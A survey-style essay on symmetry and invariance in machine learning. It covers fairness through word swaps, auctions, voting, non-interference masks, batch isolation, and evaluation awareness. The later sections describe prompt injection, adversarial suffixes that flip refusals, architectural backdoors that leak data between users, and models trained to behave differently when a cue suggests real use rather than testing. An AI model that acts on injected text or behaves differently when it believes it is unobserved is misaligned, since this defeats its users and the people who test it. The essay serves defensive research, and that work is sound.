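Basu and colleagues applied the same idea to people. The user lists pairs of words, such as man–woman and he–she, and all other words count as neutral. The transformation g exchanges the words in each pair and leaves the neutral ones alone. If X is the beginning of a text and Y is a continuation, the model is fair in their sense if

P(gY | gX) = P(Y | X)

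for every X and Y. This covers several situations:

- "Doctor" is as probable after "she worked as a" as after "he worked as a".
- "Dad" is as probable after "he is a" as "mom" is after "she is a".
- After "the doctor said that", "he" and "she" are equally probable. The swap leaves this opening unchanged, so the model's predictions have to be symmetric too.

Group averaging gives any language model this property. Suppose a model gives "nurse" a probability of 6% after "she worked as a" and 1% after "he worked as a". The averaged model gives it 3.5% in both cases. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its words, so if the equation holds for each next word, it holds for whole sentences.

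Basu and colleagues tried this on the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 117 million weights, far fewer than current models, so the experiment is best seen as a first demonstration. They prompted the model with openings written by Emily Sheng and colleagues, such as "The woman worked as" and "The gay man was known for". The model generated 500 short continuations for each group of people on each of two topics, respect and occupation. An automatic classifier, which matches human labels about 80% of the time, then rated each text as showing positive, negative or neutral regard for the person.

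The original GPT-2 treated the groups very differently. Averaging removed most of the gap, and Basu and colleagues blame the rest on the classifier. With the same random choices, the averaged model writes identical texts about a gay man and a straight man, apart from the swapped word. But the classifier rated a text that called the man a great champion of good morals as positive only for the straight man. Its labels differed for three of the five pairs they printed. The exact symmetry let them separate bias in the classifier from bias in the model.

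A model can treat groups equally and still treat them badly. Basu and colleagues found in 2023 that when GPT-2 wrote negative text about one group, averaging made its text about the others more negative too. Their new method generates a few words for each version of the opening, keeps the words that a classifier rates best, and repeats. The groups then get the same text, which is more positive. If the random choices are the same, a biased classifier can't break this symmetry, because it picks from the same candidates whichever group the user asked about. But its bias can still affect which text the groups get.

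### Combinations of groups

A model can look fair to women and fair to Black people while treating Black women badly. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants who are Black women, Black men, White women and White men. If its model accepts all the Black men and White women and rejects all the Black women and White men, then men, women, Black people and White people all have an acceptance rate of 50%.

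Exact symmetries for both gender and race prevent a model from treating Black women differently from White men. If the model's decision never changes when "man" and "woman" are exchanged, or when "Black" and "White" are, then Black women get the same decision as Black men, who get the same decision as White men. This requires one model to have both symmetries at once, whereas the GPT-2 experiments of 2022 handled each pair of groups separately.

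Baltaji, Basu and Varshney (2023), in *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks*, combined gender, race and sexual orientation in one version of GPT-2. These three pairs have eight combinations, so full averaging takes eight runs of the model. In their more efficient design, computation grows with the sum of the group sizes, here six, instead of the product. The saving is small for three pairs, but for ten pairs the sum is 20 and the product is 1,024. The more efficient design can represent fewer functions, though on GPT-2 it reduced the differences between groups and predicted ordinary text almost as well as full averaging.

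### What the word lists leave out

Even for gender, it is hard to list the pairs of words to swap. "His book" becomes "her book" and "I saw him" becomes "I saw her", so both "his" and "him" turn into "her". Swapping "her" back then has two possible results, but a group action has to be reversible. Basu and colleagues therefore left these words out of the list.

Leaving out words such as "his" makes them neutral, so the averaged model has to give "his" the same probability after "the woman lost" as after "the man lost". If the original probabilities were 1% and 41%, both become 21%, and the model writes "the woman lost his" far too often. The effect on ordinary text was modest. With the gender list, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 23.85 to 24.82 on a set of Wikipedia articles. It hardly changed with the lists for race and sexual orientation, which contained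 one pair each.

They also tried a relaxed version that keeps the original model's probabilities for "he", "she", "his", "her" and "him". Perplexity was 23.86, almost exactly the original value, and the gaps in regard still shrank. But this version guarantees only the probabilities of certain next words, not of whole sentences, since most sentences about a person contain a pronoun.

A more serious problem is that a text can reveal someone's group without using any listed word. In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program that marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and those of graduates of two women's colleges. A designer could add "women's" and "men's" to the list, but a women's college has no obvious male counterpart. If the college is the only clue to gender in a résumé, the swap leaves the résumé unchanged. The equation then requires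 only that the résumé's score equal itself, which puts no limit on how harshly the program scores it.

Names, schools and postcodes that reveal a person's group in this way are called proxies. Adding them to the list doesn't work well, because they carry other information. A first name can suggest age, religion and social class as well as gender, so no single name is the right replacement. Changing a postcode also changes the journey to work. Baltaji and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on word lists that people must construct responsibly.

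### Differences that matter

The swap also removes differences that a good answer should reflect. If a woman asks whether she needs a prostate examination, a model that satisfies the definition must be exactly as likely to answer "yes" as if a man had asked, although women don't normally have a prostate. After a sentence about a pregnant patient that contains no listed words, the model must assign "he" and "she" equal probability. A designer could make exceptions for such topics, but would have to think of them all in advance.

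A fair decision sometimes requires knowing a person's group. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave an example in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). Suppose the most talented students in a minority are steered towards engineering and the less talented towards finance, while the reverse happens in the majority. An employer who looks for talent by hiring finance graduates, and ignores which group they belong to, will pick the less talented members of the minority.

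*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) makes a related argument against removing all demographic information from a model's internal representation of a person. This removal is a stronger requirement than keeping the output the same when a word is swapped, because it gives the representations, and therefore the decisions based on them, the same statistical distribution in every group. The paper argues that this conflicts with most popular definitions of fairness whenever the outcome is more common in one group than in another.

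A calculation shows the conflict with one of them, which requires a lender to approve the same share t of people who would repay, and the same share u of people who would not, in each group. If a share p of a group would repay, the lender approves

u + p(t − u)

of that group. Suppose p is 0.6 in one group and 0.2 in the other. The approval rates then differ by 0.4(t − u), so they are equal only if t = u. In that case, the lender approves people who would repay no more often than people who wouldn't, and the model is useless. The paper does accept that models often encode more demographic information than they need, and that reducing it can help.

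### Similar people and counterfactual people

Dwork and colleagues proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly. If d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and D measures the difference between the decisions M makes about them, the requirement is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

A word swap is a special case of this inequality, because setting the distance between x and gx to zero forces the two decisions to be identical. The inequality also covers people whom no swap connects, such as two applicants with slightly different grades. Its drawback is that somebody has to choose the distance d. Basu and colleagues defend the simple swap by pointing out that it needs no such measure. That is an advantage, but choosing their word lists also involves a judgement about which people count as alike, and that judgement doesn't cover most pairs of people.

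Matt Kusner and colleagues addressed proxies in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) by comparing the decision about a person with the decision that would have been made if the same person had belonged to another group. Belonging to another group might also have changed the person's school or neighbourhood, so the comparison requires a causal model of how group membership affects such things. In one of their examples, an insurer charges more for red cars, and members of one ethnic group prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than other people.

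To put numbers on this, let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and let U be a driver's aggressiveness, which the insurer can't observe. The redness of the car is X = U + 2A. The table compares two ways of setting the premium for a driver with U = 1 who is not in the group:

| Premium | Actual driver (A = 0, X = 1) | Only the group entry changed (A = 1, X = 1) | Driver if born into the group (A = 1, X = 3) |
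|---|---|---|---|
| 200 + 100X | 300 | 300 | 500 |
| 200 + 100(X − 2A) | 300 | 100 | 300 |

The first formula passes the simple swap test because it ignores the group entry, but it charges members of the group 200 more than equally good drivers outside it. The second charges equally good drivers the same, but it fails the simple test because it uses the group entry to correct for the group's taste in cars. The two tests therefore give opposite results for each formula.

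In this example, the counterfactual change is a group action too. It exchanges (A = 0, X = 1) with (A = 1, X = 3), and doing it twice changes nothing. A designer could build in the symmetry by giving the network only X − 2A. The invariance would then hold for any weights, but it would be the right invariance only if the causal model were correct. If having A = 1 adds 1.5 to the redness of a person's car rather than 2, the network would be exactly invariant to the wrong change and would undercharge people with A = 1.

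Singh (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Bias by Treating Fairness as a Symmetry Operation*, defends flipping only the group entry, on the grounds that this requires no knowledge of causes, but accepts that the method misses effects that pass through correlated features. The flip is a good, easy check because a model that fails it deserves a closer look, but the red-car formula shows that passing it is weak evidence of fairness. Singh encourages the symmetry with a penalty during training, so it is learned rather than built in. He tested the method on four synthetic datasets.

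### Approximate tests for larger models

Recent work on language models mostly no longer requires exact equality. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) compares collections of outputs for two groups and requires the average difference between them to stay below a chosen tolerance. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changes only the demographic words in a prompt and requires similar behaviour on the task, but not identical text. It argues that standard training with rewards doesn't enforce this, and adds training objectives that do.

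Larger models may already come close to equal treatment on simple tests. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of that name, describes an experiment in which models summarised how well versions of a résumé with different demographic details suited a job. Command A, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2 each failed a median of 1% of the tests for race, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 0%. Smaller models did worse. Building in a symmetry under swaps of these details could at best eliminate such failures for the swaps that somebody had listed.

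The report also notes that the fairness of a whole hiring system depends mostly on the earlier search for suitable résumés, because a perfectly even-handed summary doesn't help an applicant whose résumé the search never found.

### People as rows in a table

The problems with word lists disappear when the input identifies people only by their position. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, the input can be a table of bids with a row for each bidder and a column for each item. Reordering the rows exchanges the bidders exactly, without anyone having to decide which words are counterparts of each other.

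In 2019, Paul Dütting and colleagues trained neural networks to design auctions that bring in as much money as possible. Two years later, Jad Rahme and colleagues built in equivariance to reordering the bidders and the items, using the same tied weights as in the table of film ratings. If two bidders swap bids, they also swap what they win and what they pay, whatever the weights are. This symmetry doesn't make honest bidding the best strategy, so the designers encourage it separately by penalising the network during training for any gain a bidder could make by lying.

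Anonymity of this kind rules out some profitable auctions. Suppose the seller believes that one bidder's value for a painting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and another's anything from 0 to 2. Under Roger Myerson's 1981 theory of optimal auctions, the seller compares 2v − 1 for the first bidder with 2v − 2 for the second, where v is the bid. A bid of 0.9 from the first bidder scores 0.8 and beats a bid of 1.3 from the second, which scores 0.6. This handicap pushes the second bidder to pay more. An anonymous auction can't apply it, because the handicap depends on who made the bid.

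Voting rules have two symmetries. Reordering the voters should leave the winner unchanged, and renaming the candidates should rename the winner in the same way. In 2021, Cem Anil and Xuchan Bao trained networks that ignore the order of the voters, both to imitate existing voting rules and to find new ones that leave voters better off overall.

The two symmetries together can make it impossible to name a single winner. If one voter prefers Ann to Bob and another prefers Bob to Ann, exchanging the candidates' names produces the same two ballots in the other order. The winner must stay the same because the order of the ballots does not matter, but must also change because the names were exchanged. The rule therefore has to declare a tie, draw lots or use other information. The symmetries also do not guarantee a sensible rule, since a rule that elects the candidate with the fewest votes can satisfy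 both.

If a network treats job applicants as interchangeable rows in a table, their order is guaranteed not to affect the result. Their ethnicity still can, because the evidence of it is in the contents of each row and moves with the row. Similarly, the results of an auction network may not depend on who the bidders are, but a rich bidder can still outbid a poor one.

### Cooperating with strangers

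Exact symmetries can also help agents that have to cooperate without having met. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues (2020) described a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They each get a reward only if they choose the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other.

Two agents that train together can settle on any one of the nine better levers and earn 1 every time. But if each training run picks one of the nine at random, agents from different runs match only one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. An agent that is equivariant to reordering the nine identical levers can't favour any one of them, so its best choice is the tenth, and two such agents earn 0.9.

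Darius Muglich and colleagues applied this idea in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The rules treat the five card colours alike, so any of the 120 ways of rearranging the colours gives an equivalent game. Agents that train together can develop a private code that agents trained separately won't understand, in which a hint about red, for example, means "play your newest card". Building in the colour symmetry rules out codes that single out a colour. The researchers found that it improved play between agents that had not trained together, and that they could add it to agents that were already trained.

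Regular partners could do better in the lever game by agreeing on a lever beforehand. An equivariant agent can follow such an agreement only if it receives the agreement as an additional input.

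## Which safety requirements have the form of a symmetry?

A rule against explaining how to make nerve gas is a single-input requirement. People can check it on one input and its output, and a single answer that gives the instructions shows that an assistant has broken it. Equal treatment of men and women by a lender is a relational requirement, which compares the outputs for two or more inputs, so one rejected application can't show whether the lender meets it. Symmetries are also relational, which limits the safety requirements they can secure.

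### Rules about one run and about several

Computer scientists drew the same distinction for ordinary software. A trace is the record of everything a program does in one run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace property as a set of allowed traces, and a program has the property if all its traces are in the set. "Never write to the network after reading from a file" is an example. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed programs, each represented by the set of all its possible traces, so it can require one trace to match another. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) gives information flow and robustness as examples of requirements that nobody can check by looking at each run separately.

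One way to see the difference is to ask how many runs it takes to prove that a system has broken a rule. The last two examples come from Clarkson and Schneider:

| Requirement | Runs needed to prove a violation |
|---|---|
| The assistant never explains how to make nerve gas | 1 |
| Two applicants who differ only in ethnicity get the same decision | 2 |
| A program that stores a secret in k pieces never outputs all k, over all its runs | up to k |
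| The average response time over all runs is at most one second | no finite number is enough |

In the last row, later runs could always be quick enough to bring the average down.

Two runs are enough to refute an invariance. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any requirement that k runs can refute is equivalent to an ordinary trace property of k copies of the program running side by side. An engineer can therefore check an invariance by giving x to one copy of a network and gx to another, and treating matching outputs as a requirement on each single run of the pair.

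Relational requirements can also fail when an engineer only removes behaviour. Suppose a program may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, and the rule is that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret. The program obeys the rule, because 0 and 1 are both possible whatever the secret is. If an engineer deletes the first two options, the program does nothing new, but it now always reveals the secret. A trace property can't fail in this way. An exact invariance can't either, because if every pair of runs matches, removing some runs leaves only pairs that already matched.

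### Why no invariance can forbid an answer

A network can be invariant to every transformation and still be unsafe. If it outputs the same instructions for making nerve gas, y₀, for every input, then f(gx) = y₀ = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g, including rotations, reorderings and word swaps. Building in an invariance doesn't usually prevent such a constant output, because setting the last layer's weights to zero leaves only its biases, which are the same for every input.

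The same argument shows that an invariance alone guarantees a single-input requirement only if the requirement forbids nothing. A guaranteed requirement must hold for every invariant function, including every constant one. For each possible output, some constant function returns it on every input, so the requirement must allow every output for every input.

Equivariance, f(gx) = g f(x), rules out some constant networks, because a network that always outputs y₀ satisfies it only if gy₀ = y₀. But many harmful outputs meet this condition. For example, instructions for making nerve gas that don't contain "he" or "she" are unchanged when those words are swapped. A self-driving car with a built-in mirror symmetry can't always turn left, because it must turn right in the mirrored scene, but it can always turn towards the nearest pedestrian, whose position is mirrored too.

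Equivariance forbids an output y for an input x only if some transformation leaves x unchanged and changes y. If there is no such transformation, we can change any equivariant function to output y for x and gy for gx, for every transformation g, and it will still be equivariant. Suppose a car whose controller is equivariant under mirror reflection approaches an obstacle in the exact middle of a road that looks the same in a mirror. The car can't swerve to either side, but it can brake or drive straight into the obstacle.

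### Certifying an orbit from one case

A symmetry can help to secure a single-input requirement when combined with checks on some outputs. The requirement must have the same symmetry, meaning that for every symmetry transformation g, an output y is acceptable for x exactly when gy is acceptable for gx. If a check shows that the network's output f(x) is acceptable for x, then g f(x) is acceptable for gx. By equivariance, g f(x) is the network's output for gx, so one check covers every input in the orbit of x.

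For example, a network might read ten alarms, each on or off, and be required to shut down a factory if three or more are on. If the network ignores the order of the alarms, its 1,024 possible inputs fall into 11 orbits, one for each number of alarms that are on. Checking one input from each orbit is then enough to prove that the network always obeys the rule. Without the symmetry, those 11 checks would prove nothing about the other 1,013 inputs. The checks are still needed, because a network that never shuts the factory down could have the same symmetry.

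Now suppose that alarm 1 is the fire alarm and the rule is to shut down whenever it is on. This rule doesn't have the symmetry. If the network correctly keeps the factory open when only alarm 2 is on, it must also keep the factory open when only the fire alarm is on.

The same condition applies to continuous groups. Suppose a robot's controller is equivariant to rotation and outputs a velocity of (0.6, 0.8) metres per second. Its speed is 1 metre per second, and rotation doesn't change speed, so the robot stays within a speed limit of 1 in every orientation. But if the limit is 0.8 along each axis, rotating this permitted velocity by 30 degrees gives about (0.12, 0.99), which exceeds the limit. Only quarter turns and reflections that map the square of permitted velocities onto itself preserve this limit.

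If a language model's output does not depend on the order of eight documents, one test covers all 40,320 orders. But each set of documents still needs its own test, and there are far too many sets to test them all.

### Keeping a secret out of an answer

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a requirement called non-interference. As Clarkson and Schneider restate it, removing the commands of users with a high security clearance must not affect anything that users with a low clearance observe. For a network with an ordinary input a and a secret s, the corresponding requirement is

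f(a, s) = f(a, s′)

for every a and any two secrets s and s′. This is an invariance. Its group contains every way of exchanging the possible secrets with one another, and each orbit contains all the inputs with the same a. Nobody has to decide which secret is the counterpart of which, as they would with a word swap, because all secrets must give the same output.

A designer can enforce non-interference by cutting every path from the secret s to the output, so that the output depends only on a. Deleting the secret is simpler, unless another part of the system needs it. For example, a login tool may need a password that must not affect the assistant's reply.

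An answer token that can't attend to a secret can still receive it in two layers, by attending to a note that attends to the secret. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) deliberately leaves such a path open. In its Go experiments, a model writes an explanation of a board position and makes a claim about the position. The claim's tokens can attend to the explanation but not to the board, so information about the board can reach the claim only through the explanation's tokens. But the internal numbers of those tokens may contain information about the board that their words don't express. The mask therefore doesn't guarantee that a reader can find the basis for the claim in the text.

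The causal mask of an ordinary language model already provides one form of non-interference, since later tokens can't affect the outputs at earlier positions. Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, describes a mask for any marked passage. Tokens inside the passage can attend to one another and to earlier text, but no token outside can attend to a token inside. The proof goes layer by layer:

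1. Before the first layer, the representation of each outside token depends only on that token and its position.
2. In each layer, an outside token draws only on other outside tokens. If changing the passage hasn't changed their representations so far, it doesn't change them in this layer either.
3. The same step applies to every later layer, so the passage never affects the outside tokens.

This holds for any weights, but only if the new passage has as many tokens as the old one. Otherwise, the positions of the later tokens change, and the length alone could distinguish "guilty" from "not guilty". Russinovich recommends padding passages to a fixed length when their length must stay secret.

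He tested the mask on ten models with 0.5 billion to 120 billion weights. When he changed the passage, every number computed outside it stayed identical to the last bit. The models could answer all eight questions about facts in the passage without the mask and none with it. Some of these models also pass information through a running summary of the text, which a mask can't block. For them, the program has to recompute the summary without the passage.

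The exact mask also helps check measurements of leakage. In one test, about 5% of the five-word sequences in a hidden passage appeared in a model's output. The figure was the same with the exact mask, which lets nothing leak, because the rest of the document contained some of the same phrases.

The guarantee also depends on the surrounding software. Servers often store the results of processing a text for reuse. If a server stores results from a request in which the passage was visible and reuses them in a request where it should be hidden, the guarantee fails. An untrusted author must also be unable to write the marker that ends the hidden passage. Russinovich warns against training a model to ignore marked text instead of using the mask, because such training doesn't provide non-interference.

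### Isolating users from one another

When a server processes several users' requests in one batch, each user's answer should be invariant to any change in the other requests. Most layers of a transformer process each request separately, but some common ways of saving computation don't.

One of these is dynamic quantisation, which rounds numbers to a coarse scale chosen while the model runs. Suppose the program divides the largest number in the batch by 127 and rounds everything to a multiple of the result. If the largest number is 1.27, it rounds to multiples of 0.01, and 0.034 becomes 0.03. If another user's request produces a 12.7, it rounds to multiples of 0.1, and the same 0.034 becomes 0. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 200 publicly hosted models in which dynamic quantisation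 let one request affect another. It also cites earlier work on models that send tokens to specialised sub-networks. In some designs, each sub-network accepts a limited number of tokens from the whole batch, so one user's tokens can displace another's.

These leaks are accidental, but someone who can edit a model's architecture could add one deliberately. Küchler and colleagues wrote a program that examines the operations in a model and proves, where it can, that no information passes between requests. The proof assumes that other software translates those operations faithfully for the chip, so it doesn't cover effects such as rounding that varies with batch size.

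Isolation can also fail outside the model. In 2023, a caching bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a compromised server program could make one user's computation use another's stored data without changing the model. When "Alice" and "Bob" each introduced themselves, both got a reply that began "Hello, Alice!"

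Their remedy gives the main server program only encrypted data. A small monitor decrypts the data for the graphics chip, records which user owns each stretch of memory and stops any operation that would mix two users' data. The monitor has 5,600 lines of code, whereas vLLM, a popular server program, has 146,000, and PyTorch, a library that such programs use, has 2.4 million. People who rely on the guarantee therefore have far less code to trust, though they still have to trust the hardware. With the system in place, a server could handle 4% to 10.7% fewer requests. The system doesn't address side channels, such as response times that might reveal information to an attacker.

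### Untrusted text and the price of ignoring it

In a prompt injection attack, a web page or an email contains instructions that an assistant mistakes for its user's. Russinovich's mask stops this completely for any text inside the marked passage, but he notes that "Inert also means *unusable*". The assistant can't summarise a web page if the mask prevents it from drawing on the page's text.

This loss of accuracy is the same for every form of non-interference. Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and depends on a fact that appears only in the hidden text. A model that satisfies the requirement is right half the time, however large it is.

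The direction of the attention mask also matters. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (2025) gives every token a trust level and prevents tokens from attending to others with a higher level, so a low-trust token can't read a secret directly. But high-trust tokens can still attend to low-trust ones, so an instruction in an untrusted email can influence them. Preventing that requires a mask that stops tokens from attending to others with a lower level.

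*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) proposes a weaker requirement that lets a model use untrusted text. If two untrusted texts have the same meaning for the task, the model must make the same decisions about refusing, using tools and writing to memory. For example, adding a meaningless string of characters to a dangerous request must not turn a refusal into compliance. Researchers have found strings that do this to some models.

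Pant and colleagues argue that no amount of training can guarantee that a model meets this requirement if instructions and untrusted text pass through the same network. The word "delete" has the same initial representation whether it comes from the developer or from a web page, and attention lets either occurrence influence the model's decisions. Training covers a finite number of ways to encode a request, but an attacker might try any of unlimited others.

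But a trained model may still meet the requirement without a guarantee, so the argument doesn't establish the paper's claim that perfect prevention is impossible. In the paper's test of five kinds of attack, two models changed the wording of their replies but refused every time. Somebody might also, in principle, prove the property for particular weights, as Gross and colleagues did for accuracy in very small networks, though nobody is close to doing so for a large language model.

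Pant and colleagues exclude three designs from their result: separate networks for trusted and untrusted text, masks between the two, and a separate program that decides which actions to allow. These designs can apply non-interference to only some of a system's outputs. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page. One component sees only this request and allows the assistant to read the page but not to send email. Another reads the page and writes the summary. No change to the page can give the assistant permission to send an email, although a malicious page can still corrupt the summary. The design doesn't help if the user says, "Do whatever my manager's email asks", because the permissions then have to depend on the email.

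### Allowing a small effect

Exact non-interference is also too strict for statistics. Suppose a hospital wants to publish the share of its patients who smoke without revealing whether any particular patient does. If changing one patient's record could never change the result, then changing all the records one at a time couldn't change it either, so the result would contain no information about the patients.

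Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, allows each record a small effect. A procedure M that involves some randomness satisfies it if

P(M(x) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in S)

for every set S of possible results and any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's record. With ε = 0, this is exact non-interference.

For example, each patient might give the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. A smoker is then three times as likely as a non-smoker to answer yes, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If 40% of the patients smoke, about 45% answer yes, and the hospital can calculate the 40% from this because it knows the probabilities. If patients gave true and false answers equally often, ε would be zero and the hospital would learn nothing.

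Unlike an exact invariance, the guarantee from differential privacy weakens as more records change. With the privacy parameter ε set to 0.1, changing one record can raise the probability of a result by at most about 11%, but changing ten can multiply it by as much as 2.7. Developers can train a network with differential privacy by limiting how much each example affects the weights and adding random noise, so that the trained weights reveal little about any one example.

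### The same behaviour in tests and in use

Developers test a model before they release it and hope it will behave the same way afterwards. If its behaviour were invariant to the change from testing to use, passing a test would certify the corresponding case in use, just as checking one input certifies every input in its orbit.

The cues that distinguish a test from real work can be anywhere in the input, including the wording of the task, the available tools and how much is at stake. A designer therefore can't enforce this invariance by removing a single field that labels tests, and no formula turns a test into the corresponding piece of real work.

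Language models can pick up these cues to some extent. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that the best model they tried, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, ranked them correctly 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes later work in which researchers could read the distinction from a model's internal activity, even when it was only weakly related to what the model wrote about being tested. So asking a model whether it thinks it is in a test may miss some of this awareness.

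Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, treats the problem as a leak of information. Let R be the setting, either testing or use, and let Z be everything the model receives. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. It is zero if Z reveals nothing, and at most ln 2, or about 0.69, if the two settings are equally likely. The model's actions depend on R only through Z, so they can't contain more information about R than Z does. If each action causes a harm between 0 and B, it follows that

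|average harm in tests − average harm in use| ≤ B√(2 I(Z; R))

To see what this means in practice, suppose the only difference is a single cue that identifies the setting correctly with some probability. Harm is 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't. The last column is for a model that misbehaves exactly when the cue points to real use:

| How often the cue is right | Upper bound on the gap | Gap produced by acting on the cue |
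|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 75% | 51 points | 50 points |
| 90% | 86 points | 80 points |

A weak cue therefore allows only a small gap, but a model may receive many cues. If the cues are independent and each is right 55% of the time, the majority of 101 cues is right about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time.

The bound is less useful for real tests. Nobody can calculate I(Z; R) for long conversations, and it is large whenever tests contain more dangerous requests than ordinary use, even if the model behaves consistently. The proof also works only if the same action does the same harm in both settings, although Santos-Grueiro's definition allows the harm to differ. For example, deleting a file may be harmless in a test environment but harmful when the file belongs to a customer. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026)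 derives a similar limit on differences in behaviour and cautions that this limit is neither necessary nor sufficient for verifying that a model is aligned.

Santos-Grueiro also tried to train the invariance into two models with 7 billion and 8 billion weights. He used a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the setting from the numbers computed in the model's last block, and trained the model to make the probe fail. In one task, the model had learned to agree with a false claim when the user was a flat-earther but not when the user was a scientist. In another, it wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. The training could stop both behaviours without lowering scores on simple checks of usefulness.

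But the probe's accuracy did not reliably show whether the training had worked. In one run on the flat-earth task, its accuracy fell to about chance at roughly half the training pressure needed to stop the bad behaviour. In the insecure-code task, the behaviour stopped while the probe could still identify the setting. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes such behaviour harder to learn but can't guarantee its removal. These tasks were also easier than the real problem, because the cue was an explicit statement about the user or the year that a designer could have deleted from the prompt.

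Testers can instead try to make the tests match real use. If everything a model receives, including the results of its tool calls, has the same distribution in both settings, then I(Z; R) is zero and the model's actions also have the same distribution in both, whatever its weights. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses records of the institute's work with Claude Code, a coding assistant, to measure how well models can distinguish tests from real use. Matching the software environment may remove some cues, but cues from the task itself "may be unavoidable", according to the case study. Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to these models, so testers have no real examples to copy.

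## Could meaning or moral principle be written as a symmetry?

If an assistant advises a company to report Colin to the police for embezzlement, it should give the same advice about Ahmed when the facts are the same. This is an equivariance, because changing the name and then asking for advice should give the same result as asking for advice and then changing the name. Mathematicians draw the two orders as paths along the sides of a square, and say that the diagram commutes if both paths give the same result.

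Names are an easy case because anyone can write down exactly how to swap them. Several writers have suggested extending this approach much further, to moral principles in general.

The blog post *Alignment from equivariance II* develops its author's earlier suggestion that designers could express moral rules as commuting diagrams and build them into a network. The author hoped that a single correction during training would carry over to many similar cases, as it does in equivariant image models, but called this a speculative research direction and did not know how to build in even one moral rule.

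When the author presented the idea at the London Institute for Safe AI, Philip Kreer and Nicky Case objected that language models handle wording, while moral rules concern meaning. Slightly rewording a sentence can completely change its representation inside the model, so a diagram that holds for one wording may fail for another.

One proposal is to test for meaning through translation. The tester asks a model "Should I do X?" in English, has the model translate the question into German, and asks it again in German. If the model answers "yes" and "ja", it is language-equivariant on that question. For longer answers, the model also has to judge whether each answer is a reasonable translation of the other. The moral diagrams would then use only questions that pass this test.

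A model that approves of something in English and condemns it in German clearly has no settled position. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a model that answered at random would agree with itself on half of all yes/no questions, and one that always answered yes would agree on all of them. The same model also writes the translation and judges the match, so it can miss its own mistakes. One reader liked the idea but replied that the quantities to test inside a language model are far less well defined than those in an image network.

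### Changing the moral framework

Developers often train language models with a reward function, fitted to human ratings, that scores each answer. The raters disagree about morals, so the score is a kind of average of their views. *Moral gauge theory*, another post that its author labels speculative, proposes a reward that wouldn't depend on the choice of moral framework.

The mathematics comes from electromagnetism. Each text x has a value φ(x), its moral content, and each moral framework is a coordinate system for describing φ. Changing the framework changes the description:

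φ(x) → e^{iα(x)} φ(x)

Physicists call this a gauge transformation. It rotates φ by an angle α(x), which may differ from one text to the next. Because the angles vary, comparing the values of φ for two texts requires a second field, the connection, which converts between their coordinates. Only quantities that don't depend on α describe anything real. The author hopes that a reward built from such quantities would still work in unfamiliar situations, where a reward fitted to human ratings may fail.

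In electromagnetism the simplest of these quantities is |φ|², the squared size of φ. Suppose one framework gives a white lie the value 3 and another gives it −3. A 180-degree rotation turns one value into the other, and |φ|² is 9 in both. The reward is now the same under both frameworks, but only because it no longer depends on whether the lie was right or wrong. Comparing the lie with another act could recover some of that information, but the comparison would depend on the connection, which somebody has to choose.

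After a commenter linked to Timothy Nguyen's critique of a gauge theory of economics, the author agreed that choosing the connection is difficult. The post doesn't specify the group of transformations either, and the only implementation it suggests is a penalty during training. Noether's theorem is also supposed to supply moral conservation laws, but it requires equations of motion that nothing makes a trained reward function obey. More modestly, the author suggests using the idea as a diagnostic, since developers have reason to doubt that a reward function will generalise if it lacks the expected invariance.

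*Symmetry, Relativity, and Superposition*, a post that drew no replies, makes a looser analogy with physics. It asserts that every symmetry among a language model's word vectors must have a conserved quantity, but admits that language is discrete and that nobody has defined the equivalent of a Lagrangian. It also describes a small experiment on BERT, an older language model, to find a rule that turns a word's vector in a present-tense sentence into its vector in the past tense. A linear rule fitted the training data of 39 words and sentences perfectly, which is unsurprising because the rule had about 590,000 adjustable numbers. On five new words, the similarity between predicted and actual vectors was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match in direction.

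### Operations that nobody can undo

Many operations on text or data can't be undone, so they can't belong to a group. *Position* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces groups with categories, which consist of objects and arrows between them. One arrow can follow another, like transformations in a group, but arrows need not be reversible.

Adding an item to the front of a list is an example. Let f be a network that reads lists, and write (h, t) for the list with first item h and remainder t. The network has the required structure if

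f(empty list) = r₀ and f(h, t) = r(h, f(t))

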